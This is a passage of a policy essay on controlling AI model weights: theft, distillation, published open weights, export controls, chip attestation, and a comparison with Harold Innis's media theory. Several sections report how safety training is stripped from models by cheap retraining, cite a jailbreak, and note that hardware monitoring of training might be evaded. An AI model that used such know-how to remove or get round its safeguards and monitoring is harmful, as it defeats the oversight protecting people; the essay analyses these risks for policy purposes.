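A thief does save less as time passes. Suppose a stolen model cost $78 million to train, as GPT-4 reportedly did, and the cost of matching it falls as fast as the compute required. If that compute falls 3-fold a year, the low end of Barnett's range, a competitor could train an equivalent for $26 million after one year and under $9 million after two. At 60-fold, it would cost $1.3 million after one year. A laboratory that keeps its weights safe for two years has therefore protected most of their commercial value.

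The danger may not shrink as the price falls. Software companies can fix the flaws that a stolen model finds, so the model may become less useful for hacking quite quickly. It would remain useful for designing a biological weapon for longer, because people's bodies can't be patched the way software can.

Distillation weakens secrecy more gradually. A competitor must repeat the process for each new model and loses access if the provider manages to cut it off, but it keeps whatever its own model has already learned. It also needs chips for the training, so Anthropic argues that export controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training. Controls on chips and weights support each other here, though a company that distils needs fewer chips than one that does all the work itself.

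A laboratory that keeps its weights secret can withhold them from people in every country without asking any foreign government, which no export rule can do. Withholding them from its own government may be harder. RAND mostly assumes that the spies are foreign, but it warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services are used to operating against domestic targets.

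Each company's security also protects only its own weights. Suppose five companies hold models of similar ability and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five keep them is 59% after one year and 35% after two. A spy who wants the ability and does not care whose model it is can target the least careful company. The European rule that developers of the largest models must protect them from intruders could raise the minimum level of security, but only among companies that want European customers.

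Guarding the weights also doesn't protect the ideas behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, notes that a researcher can reveal some training methods in a short conversation and that a visitor might glimpse others on a screen. Competitors who learn these methods can train their own models, and some will release the weights publicly. In August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model it had trained partly by distillation.

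## Weights that have been published

Meta published Muse Glimmer on purpose, but it lost control of its earlier model LLaMA. In February 2023 it offered LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted them as a torrent on the message board 4chan. Everyone who downloads a torrent also passes pieces of the file to other people, so there is no central server for a court to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to GitHub and Hugging Face, where programmers share code and models. This got some links and download tools removed but did not affect the torrent or the copies people already had. Within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops, and in July Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

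The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that let anyone copy, change or sell it, so nobody had grounds for a takedown request. That month Italy's privacy regulator acted against DeepSeek's app, which disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights. In February the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions Chinese censors would have blocked. Publishing the weights had therefore weakened Beijing's control over the model as well as everyone else's. Such modified versions are now common. Gomes notes that by 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models and its users were increasingly creating their own variants.

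The best open models of 2026 are also Chinese. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to the investor Tunguz. In August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, a much smaller model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During the delay Zhipu could still decide who used the model, and selected security partners tested it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu then published all 320 billion weights under a licence as permissive as R1's.

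### Why nobody can verify a deletion

A company can easily prove that it has a file of model weights. An inspector who also has a copy asks for the numbers at a few random positions, and only somebody with the file can answer. No such test can prove that a company does not have the file. If the company wipes a disk in front of inspectors, they learn only that this disk is empty, and another disk could still hold a copy.

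Barnett warns that tamper-proof training records might not be enough even for a model that has never left its developer, because someone could reconstruct the weights from physical signals that the hardware gives off while it runs. This would be much easier for a developer that wanted to keep a secret copy than for an outsider.

After publication, nobody knows who holds the weights, and the copies soon stop being identical. A website can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash while leaving the model's behaviour practically the same, so the website would not recognise a copy that someone had compressed, retrained or edited. Investigators can sometimes identify a model from how it behaves, but only case by case.

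### Training away the safeguards

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in its training, by adjusting the weights with examples of good answers. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Someone who has the weights can adjust them again to remove the refusals, which takes far less computing than the original training because the model already has the ability to answer.

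Retraining a published model to remove its safeguards costs very little compared with building one. Such retraining cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400, according to a congressional report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute has found that existing techniques for protecting safeguards against retraining are not good enough.

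Gomes argues that restricting weights misses the real weakness, because hosted models have it too. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's paid retraining service to undo the safety training of a closed model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But a company that sells such a service can inspect the customer's examples, test the retrained model and withdraw it. It can also correct its mistakes, as Anthropic did when it gave every user of Fable 5 a new filter after the Amazon jailbreak. The developer of a published model can offer a safer version, but people who want the unsafe one will keep it.

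### How much time withholding gains

Withholding weights delays free access to an ability only until somebody publishes a comparable model. The usual measure of this delay is how long ago the best closed models reached the level of today's best open ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks this gap with an index that combines many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the British institute AISI run their own tests.

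| Measured by | Ability and open models compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General, leading open models | 3 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General, GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

(The six months for GLM-5.2 is the time between its release and that of GPT-5.2, the closed model CAISI found most similar.)

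These figures show no clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from between six and ten months for the open models of early and mid-2025, but the gap widened slightly on Epoch AI's general measure. Lambert's *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) objects to treating the gap as a single distance, because doing so hides which abilities the open models have matched. Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests, which may make the gap look smaller than it is.

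Withholding a model therefore seems to delay free access to similar abilities by about half a year. Controls on chips may add some time, since the first open model to reach a given level usually needs expensive hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. If that still holds, anyone with a rack of AI chips will have a new ability about six months after it first appears on a company's servers, and people with a good home computer will have it within a year.

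Half a year can help defenders if they use it. Anthropic gave Mythos to partners so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an earlier version that its makers had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous to release. The Decoder reports that AISI warns a shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

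The gap also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish. Alibaba already offers some of its Qwen models only as a hosted service. In July Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI that would cover open weights, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). Since most of the leading open models come from companies under Chinese law, Beijing could do more than Washington to delay the next one, but it could not withdraw the models already published.

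### American companies that use Chinese models

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of these models. They found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny.

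Their examples show why such use is hard to measure. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures would not have shown that they used the models. Anysphere built the main model in its programming tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

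The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which was cheap, worked well and spread through small American networks before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. They consider models harder to deal with, because companies can adapt and rename them and build them into other products. Those are good reasons to think the models are harder to find, but DoorDash's evidence suggests they are easier to replace than a radio on a tower. The company estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system would take up to six months, and that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

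*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) outlines the report's 12 recommendations. The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and a national effort to build American open models that could compete on price.

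These measures would change what Americans buy, and they could work well on companies with government contracts to lose. Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot from a bill of materials, provided Anysphere filled it in honestly. But none of the measures would remove a copy from a criminal's server or affect buyers in other countries. According to IANS, the committees also found that a Chinese military project sought models from four Chinese developers for a network with no internet connection. An American procurement rule has no effect there, and even Beijing might struggle to recall a copy taken from such a network.

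Competitive American open models would give buyers a reason to switch, but publishing them would add to the weights that can't be recalled, and the Chinese military could download those too.

### Where export controls can still act

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage that everyone must pass through and only a few companies or countries control.

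Published weights are a poor target for controls. The Diffusion Rule exempted weights that anyone could download, and an American who downloads Kimi K3 is importing a model, not exporting it. Judging by how the American controls have worked so far, the better targets are the developer before publication and the hardware afterwards.

Before publication, the US government can require an American developer to get a licence, as it did with Anthropic. An article in Just Security objects that controls on open models would require developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access. Such a licence would in effect forbid publication, so it makes sense only for models that a government is prepared to keep private. Foreign developers would also still be free to publish.

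After publication, a government can still restrict the chips that large models need and the companies that run models for other people, but even these controls have limits. Zhipu was on the Entity List when it released the most capable open model for hacking. The listing may have slowed the company, but it did not prevent the release. Another Just Security article questions whether a strategy built on chokepoints still suits open models.

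Tech Policy Press argues for banning open models that fail a safety assessment, and quotes the journalist Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes. Peng argues that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the model anyway. He is right about determined users. But many people rely on cloud companies to run large models for them, and those companies would obey a ban. A ban could therefore reduce casual misuse, even though it would not stop an intelligence agency or a well-funded criminal group.

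### The case against restriction

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative could make AI less safe. People who lose legal access to a model may use it secretly, rely more on foreign cloud companies or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. In each case the authorities would see less of what people do with AI.

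The evidence for displacement is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. The survey concerns evasion of an employer's rules, which is easier and less risky than evading a national law. Gomes also points to chip smuggling, but a successful smuggler gets a limited number of chips, whereas one leaked file can supply everybody. Both examples make displacement plausible, but neither shows how much a restriction on weights would cause.

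The argument about dependence is stronger. Most countries cannot train a leading model, and many have no cloud data centres with suitable chips. Their governments and companies can rent a hosted model from abroad, or download weights and adapt a smaller model to run on equipment they already own. Cheaper hosted models still leave users dependent on the company that runs them. Gomes cites a 280-fold fall between late 2022 and late 2024 in the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, but argues that low prices may replace dependence on hardware with dependence on foreign platforms.

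When Fable 5 went offline, Anthropic's foreign customers saw the danger of relying on a model they could lose access to. The Japanese laboratory Sakana then advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open weights to customers who wanted to "control their fate".

Open weights reduce this dependence but do not end it. Another Lawfare article compares the Chinese models to subsidised telephone equipment, because a free model gives its country of origin an opening to sell the far more expensive technology around it. A ministry in Malaysia that downloads Qwen can keep its copy, but it may still need foreign chips to run it and foreign engineers to maintain it. It may also want the next version, and the developer is free to change the terms. The House chairmen note that some newer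 Chinese licences already require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

### Chips that report what they run

Gomes would leave weights open and supervise the hardware instead. The proposal relies on attestation, in which a chip produces evidence of what it is running. The chip computes a fingerprint of its software, signs it with a secret key stored inside, and sends the result to an inspector's server, which can check that the signature came from a genuine chip. One design, called FlexHEG, puts a second processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor everything that passes in and out.

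Gomes starts with three rules. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs. The most capable models would run only on registered machines, so nobody could secretly set up further copies. All supervised hardware would have to check in periodically or lose some of its functions. Chips without an internet connection could use a licence that somebody renews in person.

Ansari grades 20 such mechanisms by how close they are to working, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Inspectors could use cloud companies' billing records today. In favorable conditions, software can also tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise what they are doing. Counting operations on the chip itself still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips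 to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. Open models would probably far surpass today's closed ones in that time.

Security hardware would take up little of a chip. One proposal would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The difficulty is making the mechanism withstand an owner who can physically tamper with the chip. The H100 already counts its operations, but its designers meant the counters for finding faults, and the chip's control software can access them. Ansari thinks a realistic standard is tamper-evident hardware, which shows traces of interference, instead of hardware that nobody can break. Those traces are useful only if an inspector sees the chip, so they would not help with smuggled servers, which nobody inspects.

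Existing chips are a further gap, which Gomes considers serious but not fatal. Governments phased out leaded petrol by changing what companies could sell, without confiscating old cars. Older chips' share of computing power might also shrink quickly. If every new chip supported attestation from a certain date, and total computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, older chips would make up 40% of the total after one year, 16% after two and under 3% after four.

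That would help a government that wanted to limit the largest training runs, because a shrinking share of the world's computing power would escape supervision. It would do much less to control published models. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.3 takes up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with eight H100s and 640 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 would need five such servers. Stanford HAI put the world's existing stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, equal to more than two million of these servers. The harm from lead falls as old cars disappear, but someone who wants to run a dangerous model needs only one old server.

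Smaller models don't need an AI server, so to cover them governments would have to put attestation into home computers. Having the chips check for forbidden models would be useless, since anyone could change a model's fingerprint by altering a few weights. Barnett mentions letting chips run only approved models instead. That might be acceptable for large data centres, but on personal computers people would need official permission to run a program they had made themselves. Even if a rule required only record-keeping, the authorities could learn a lot about what someone does in private.

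Who holds the power to renew a chip's licence is also a political problem. If the US government or Nvidia held it, a country that had adopted open models to avoid depending on Americans would depend on them again. Gomes suggests giving the task to regional bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN, and letting a group of states set the rules jointly. Chip companies would still have to agree, and Nvidia would probably object because cutting a chip's functions after a missed check-in comes close to a kill switch. China would also have to put the same mechanism in Huawei's chips, or buyers could avoid it by choosing those.

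Gomes models the overall system on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify what countries do with nuclear material. They can seal equipment and count the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and somebody who steals a centrifuge's design still has to build thousands of the machines. Published weights are more like encryption software, because the file is the finished product and every copy is as good as the first. The largest models need scarce machines to run, so the comparison with nuclear inspections partly holds for them. It weakens as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models, which takes a year or less according to Epoch AI's 2025 figures.

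### How long a copy stays useful

A published model can survive indefinitely, even after it stops being important. People can still download LLaMA, but few would choose it over a newer model. On Epoch AI's index, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scores about 142, while Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released 11 months later, scores about 152. This gap is slightly larger than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An old copy quickly loses much of its value to a business whose competitors have newer models.

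An old copy of a model's published weights can still do everything it could do on the day of its release, and new security fixes may even reveal flaws for it to exploit. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Somebody with the weights could keep trying this with each new fix, even if Zhipu never published another model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could respond by delivering updates faster or by using a better model to find flaws first, so an attacker's old copy may gradually become less effective.

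Users can also improve an old copy by retraining it on recent information, connecting it to better tools or letting it reason for longer. Anysphere, for example, built a leading commercial product on Moonshot's model. A published model may therefore become more useful for some purposes after its developer has stopped working on it.

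## Where the comparison with communication media holds and where it fails

Published model weights spread quickly, like papyrus, but they don't decay. People can still download a model years later, and it works as well as it did when released. Chips, which the comparison likens to stone, are outdated within a few years. The first guess about which controls would last came from Innis's definitions of heavy and light media, and it needs checking against what he and his later readers meant by them.

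### Light files that last

Innis could pair weight with durability because the survival of an ancient text usually depended on particular objects, and heavy objects tend to be hard to destroy. The survival of a digital file does not depend on any one object. Suppose 20 people each hold a copy of a model, and each has an independent 50% chance of losing it within five years. The chance that all 20 copies disappear in that time is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, even if nobody makes a new copy.

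Each copy on its own is fragile. Chesher's *Binding Time in Digital Civilisations* reports that, as of about 2009, floppy disks typically became unreliable after five years and hard disks after 20 or 30, while computer equipment became obsolete within eight. It also describes a Bronze Age site in north-east London that archaeologists excavated in the 1990s. The excavation's digital files decayed more in about ten years than the finds had in thousands of years underground.

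A disk that still works may be unreadable, because people also need a machine that can read it and software that understands the file's format, and manufacturers keep replacing both. All the copies of a record can therefore be lost at once, since even 20 intact copies are useless if no working software can open them. Chesher therefore calls digital media a "single point of failure" for the records that depend on them.

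*Harold Innis and the Empire of Speed* (Deibert, 1999) quotes Innis on a similar bottleneck in early medieval Europe. As parchment books replaced papyrus rolls, copyists had to transfer the older works by hand, and they favoured Christian writing over pagan. Old AI models could disappear in a similar way if programmers stop adapting software to run them. This is little help to a regulator, though, because the models lost through neglect would be those nobody wants. Anyone who wants to keep using a dangerous model has a reason to maintain it.

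Innis's categories include media that are both light and lasting. He counted parchment as durable, although a traveller can carry a parchment book. Speech weighs nothing, yet Chesher lists it with stone among the media that can hold a culture together over time. The Homeric poems lasted because people kept repeating them. According to Innis, they were the work of generations of reciters, who shaped them to suit generations of listeners.

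Published weights last because many people keep copies and pass them on, often with changes. They therefore resemble an oral tradition more than papyrus, and a government trying to suppress a popular open model faces something like the task of suppressing a song. The comparison is imperfect because computers can copy weights exactly, and running a model requires chips, while singing requires no equipment.

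### The same file, hosted or published

Innis asked what kind of rule a medium helps to sustain, while governments that regulate AI ask how they can control AI itself. Answering one question does not answer the other. Papyrus was easy to carry, which helped Roman officials govern distant provinces, but we cannot infer from this whether Rome could have stopped its enemies from using papyrus.

Hosted models fit Innis's account of light media fairly well, because their answers travel far while authority stays at the centre. A company in San Francisco can answer someone in Nairobi within seconds, keep a record of the question and refuse the next one. Washington used this central control when it had Fable 5 taken offline worldwide.

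Published weights are just as light, but they extend the model's reach without extending its developer's authority. Somebody in Nairobi can use the model in ways the developer forbids, and the developer may never find out. The alphabet is a closer parallel than Roman correspondence. Innis thought a flexible alphabet favoured trade and the rise of smaller nations with distinct languages, and the scribes of the old empires could not take it back.

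Some media have strengthened first local groups and then central ones. The American media scholar James Carey, in *Space, Time, and Communications*, describes how the telegraph at first helped local and regional newspapers in the United States resist the big cities. Wire services and newspaper chains that used the same technology later undercut those papers. New York had by then long dominated the country's communications. Before independence the colonies had generally communicated with one another through London, and afterwards New York took over that role.

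Allen's study of the Canadian Press news agency supports a similar view. According to Hanke's (2008) review of *The Toronto School of Communication Theory*, Allen found that the balance between centralisation and decentralisation in telegraphic news kept shifting, and that both could happen at once, so historians would be wrong to describe its history as only one or the other. Open models may follow the same pattern. If anyone can download a very large model but most people can run it only through a few cloud companies, those companies will gain much of the control that the developer gave up.

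Innis can help a regulator understand why a rule might work badly with a particular medium, but he offers little help in finding a better rule. *Canada's Three Mute Technological Critics* finds a "strange silence" in his work about how to make practical judgements on technology. It also quotes the historian Carl Berger, who wrote that reformers thought Innis dwelt "excessively on what men could not do".

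### Chips as presses, papyrus or furs

Comparing chips with stone confuses a medium with the equipment needed to make or use it, since a chip does not carry a message from one person to another as an inscription does. Printing presses and papyrus supplies are closer equivalents, though neither is exact. Limiting the number of presses limits the number of printed books, but any ordinary computer can copy a model file, so limiting AI chips does not limit the number of copies.

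A control on chips can restrict the use of very large models already in circulation, because their weights are useless without chips. An embargo on papyrus, by contrast, could not stop people from reading the rolls they already owned.

Innis argued that the spread of Islam in the seventh century cut western Europe off from Egyptian papyrus, and that the resulting shift to parchment helped the Roman Catholic Church to power. In the passages Deibert quotes, Innis attributes much of the difference between the two materials to where they came from. Papyrus grew in a restricted area and suited centralised administration, while parchment suited decentralised administration and could be produced in any farming region, since it was made from animal skins.

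The interruption in the papyrus supply seems to have been incomplete. Buxton's *Reading Empire and Communications* describes notes Innis made after publishing *Empire and Communications*, in which he recorded that papyrus persisted under the popes until about 1050. That was about four centuries after the supposed cut-off, so either some papyrus kept arriving or the popes had very large stocks. If some kept arriving, the case resembles the smuggling of servers despite controls on AI compute.

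How easily a government can restrict AI chips depends more on where they are made than on how much they weigh. Hard disks, like AI chips, are easy to ship. According to Chesher, American factories once made all hard disks, but from the 1990s production spread, mainly to south-east Asia, until one site could easily replace another. A government that tried to restrict hard disks would have to deal with all those sites. Leading AI chips are easier to restrict because almost all of them come from TSMC.

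Chips could count as media in Innis's sense of the word. Comor (2001), in *Harold Innis and 'The Bias of Communication'*, points out that Innis used it very broadly, to include coinage, the horse, the price system and the university. But such a broad category is little help in predicting how long a licence requirement will work.

Innis's earlier histories of trade may be a better guide to chips than his theory of media. Deibert retells Innis's argument that cargo affected who lived in Canada. French ships sailed there full of goods to exchange for furs, which left little room for settlers. Ships in the British timber trade sailed out lightly loaded, so they had space for emigrants. Chesher adds that cod were spread over a wide area, which let fishing crews work independently from scattered settlements, while the fur trade depended on the Hudson's Bay Company and its managers in London.

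Innis asked where a commodity came from, who had to handle it and what travelled in the opposite direction. These questions apply even to goods that carry no messages, such as beaver pelts, and they work well for chips. American-designed chips go to Malaysia, for example, and finished weights go from there to a Chinese company in Shanghai. An export rule that covered only the chips would miss the weights, which are what the company is paying for.

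### Bias as a tendency

The first guess was that bias is a fixed property, so controls on weights would leak because weights are light. Uzwyshyn's essay *Harold Innis, Empire and AI* (March 2026) reads Innis this way, calling bias a property of the physical substance and likening it to the diagonal grain of woven cloth. *Space bias / time bias*, a University of Alberta page, uses the same image to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Clothes look and feel different depending on whether the tailor cuts with the bias of the fabric or against it. The page therefore argues that a medium makes sense only as part of a "media ecology", the whole set of media that a society uses.

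Comor also rejects the fixed reading. He treats bias as a heuristic that helps a researcher decide what to look at, and notes that Innis was careful to write that a medium "emphasizes" or "implies" something. His main example is radio, which Innis first thought might encourage public debate because listeners could telephone the studio and argue. In the United States, however, most stations depended on advertising and used the same equipment to gather large audiences for sponsors. Commerce pushed radio towards covering more territory and away from sustained thought, even though the physical medium had not changed.

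Deibert describes the biases of media as "supports and constraints". Clay made some Sumerian institutions easier to maintain and others harder, but it did not produce Sumerian culture by itself.

On this view, a file of weights has no settled bias until somebody decides what to do with it. Chesher divides Innis's analysis into three levels: the physical material, the language or code, and the social arrangements around them. A hosted model and a published one can be identical in material and code and differ only in their social arrangements. A company or government can change those arrangements more easily than it can change the other two levels.

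Innis's readers disagree about whether the Internet favours time or space. In 2001 Comor expected it to become mainly space-biased if profit-seeking companies kept controlling the main access points. Zhao, a contributor to a book that Hanke reviewed, finds that it favours time and might correct the modern neglect of time. Hanke objects that electronic signals perish easily and archived data soon become obsolete. Deibert also saw a new bias towards time, but he meant an obsession with speed, almost the reverse of the long duration that interested Innis.

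Chesher gives the most persuasive answer, that computers have shown both biases. Early machines were much better at issuing commands than at storing information. The UNIVAC I of 1951 kept its working data as vibrations in columns of hot mercury, and 126 columns held only 1,000 computer words. Customers in that era included the Census Bureau and the Air Force, which wanted to manage large populations and territories. Later computers made huge archives widely accessible, though search engines keep overwriting their records of older pages. A Facebook post is about the present moment but also joins a record of past ones. If one technology can do all this, calling weights "space-biased" tells us very little about how a particular control on them will work.

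### The charge of determinism

Critics have long accused Innis of technological determinism, the view that technology by itself shapes society. Carolyn Marvin wrote in 1983, in a passage that Comor quotes, that Innis "leaps from technological 'fact' to social 'effect'". She argued that a technical object has meaning only through what a society does with it. In *Innis, McLuhan, and Marx*, Marvin also argues that his categories of space and time misdescribe how media and social organisation affect each other and underrate the persistence of speech and gesture. Some of Innis's sentences do sound determinist, such as one that calls several ancient monarchies and the Roman Empire "essentially products of writing".

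His defenders reply that such sentences are not typical. Deibert agrees with the political scientist Robert Cox that Innis meant them as "devices to set you thinking", and points to the many passages where geography, religion and chance combine to produce a result. De Norcia, in *Of Stone, Books, and Freedom*, calls the charge false if it means that Innis traced social structure to technology alone. In Egypt, people tried to play stone off against papyrus, and politics off against religion. *Innis, McLuhan and "the power of metamorphosis"* (McLuhan's New Sciences, 2017) quotes Graeme Patterson, who thought Innis escaped determinism by treating the biases of media as relative to one another.

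Innis's defenders disagree about how to classify him. Hanke explains that Menahem Blondheim considers him a social constructivist, who believed that societies steer technology through their own choices. On this reading, when one medium becomes too dominant, people develop another to correct the imbalance. Deibert thinks that Innis took account of nature and that social constructivists neglect it.

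The defence is mostly convincing as a reading of Innis, but it does not support the first guess about AI controls. That guess infers a political effect directly from a physical fact, and Marvin faults Innis for the same inference, while Innis's defenders say he never meant anyone to make it.

### How good was the evidence?

In a 1989 review that Comor discusses, Richard Collins complained that Innis had not separated the effects of communication from those of law, family systems and military rule, and had not stated clear, testable propositions. Comor replies that Innis never expected bias to explain history by itself. Carey similarly argues in *Space, Time, and Communications* that Innis's concepts were home-made tools for examining the historical record, not "the terms of a verification model", and says that Innis distrusted universal laws. This defence is fair to Innis, but it also means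 that his ancient cases cannot confirm a prediction about chips.

Innis's use of sources was also uneven. *Empire and Communications* grew out of six lectures he gave at Oxford in May 1948. After publication he filled the margins of his copy with notes for a revised edition, and his widow, Mary Quayle Innis, added them to the 1972 version. Buxton finds that the notes draw on major works about Egypt and Babylonia that Innis had originally ignored. Innis also seems to have picked out statements that suited his developing view, even if they did not represent each work as a whole. It is unclear whether he read all these works to the end.

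The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe reviewed the book, and in a published response Innis admitted that his claims were open to criticism, but argued that archaeology had its own bias because it concentrates on the objects that happen to survive. Buxton also points out that the first edition said little about warfare and did not list it in the index. Innis's notes for the revision, which was unfinished when he died in 1952, add a good deal about metals, weapons, horses and chariots. He was therefore giving more room to causes other than communication decades before Collins complained that he had not distinguished them properly.

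### Archive and broadcast at once

Uzwyshyn applies Innis directly to AI, arguing that a language model takes over the functions of both time-biased and space-biased media. Training compresses centuries of writing into the weights, which makes the model a sort of archive. Its answers reach an enormous audience instantly and soon disappear, like a broadcast. Uzwyshyn worries about a single medium doing both jobs because Innis hoped that one medium would offset the bias of another. He compares the few companies that can build such models to the Egyptian scribes, though the companies' monopoly depends on expensive computation and scarce expertise rather than a difficult script.

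A file of weights is an archive only in a loose sense. Unlike a library, a model cannot reliably preserve original documents or show a reader where a statement came from. Uzwyshyn himself makes this criticism, writing that the model "remembers everything and attributes nothing". Losing the weights would also do little harm to the historical record as long as the libraries survived.

Innis's distinction is more useful for identifying what a control protects. A company that keeps its weights secret is protecting a stored record, while the order against Fable 5 interrupted the transmission of answers. Distillation uses a model's answers to rebuild part of what its weights store. Secrecy therefore cannot protect everything in the weights while the company keeps selling answers.

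Deibert had earlier brought Innis into the study of international relations, where few scholars had read him. Deibert works in medium theory, which studies how a means of communication affects society apart from its content. His earlier research linked parchment books to the rise of the medieval Church, and printing to the change from medieval to modern political authority. Writing about electronic networks in 1999, he argued that access to flows of money and information was becoming a more important source of power than closed control of territory. He expected security to increasingly mean protecting networks instead of borders.

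The trade in remote computing partly supports him, since a company in Shanghai can use chips in Malaysia by sending only data across borders. But AI has also made certain places more important, because the data must go to a building full of chips, and making those chips depends on TSMC's factories. A government that controls the right territory can therefore still control much of the flow of computing power. The American rule of November 2026 tries to control that flow by controlling what goes into those buildings.

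### Challengers at the margins

Innis's argument that monopolies are challenged from the margins does not depend on a medium's weight. Uzwyshyn sees open-weight models as such a challenge. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million to train, and Nvidia's market value fell by $589 billion in a single day.

China is only loosely a margin, since Alibaba is one of the world's largest technology companies. The developers of the leading open models are marginal mainly in having fewer advanced chips than their American competitors. The parallel is closer in how the challengers worked. According to Innis, the peoples who developed the alphabet on the edges of the Egyptian world wrote on Egyptian papyrus and borrowed only the simplest Egyptian signs. Chinese laboratories have used American-designed chips to train their models and, if Anthropic's accusations are right,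 have also trained them on American models' answers. In both cases the challengers drew on the centre's materials and knowledge, which gave the centre some chance to slow them down.

Innis also expected successful challengers to build monopolies of their own. Uzwyshyn found early signs of this in reports that Meta was turning away from open models. Meta did not retreat completely, since it released Muse Glimmer five months later, but Alibaba now keeps some of its models for paying users. Almost no popular "open" model meets the Open Source Initiative's strict definition, which requires open training data and code as well as weights. Someone who downloads only the weights can run and change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch, so the original developer keeps an advantage.

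Deibert prefers to read this pattern as a limited statement about how people struggle against power, and advises against treating it as a law of history. A regulator has reason to expect challengers and to look for them where its own influence is weakest, but it cannot predict from the pattern when they will arrive or how long they will remain open.

### What a balance would mean

The idea of balancing two media also carries over, though imperfectly. Chip controls and weight controls each cover some of what the other misses, so a government that relies on only one leaves open the route the other would restrict.

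Innis wanted balance for a different reason. In *A Plea for Time*, which Comor quotes, he wrote that a stable society depends on a proper balance between the concepts of space and time. He worried about universities, public debate and a culture obsessed with the present, and he hoped that competing media would keep any one group from deciding what everyone else could know. Comor explains that Innis also distinguished monopolies of knowledge from monopolies of power, meaning overwhelming military force.

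A government that controlled both the chips and the weights could come close to holding both monopolies. That might be the most effective way to restrain AI, but it would still be a poor balance by Innis's standard. Leaving a few companies in control of both would hardly meet that standard either.
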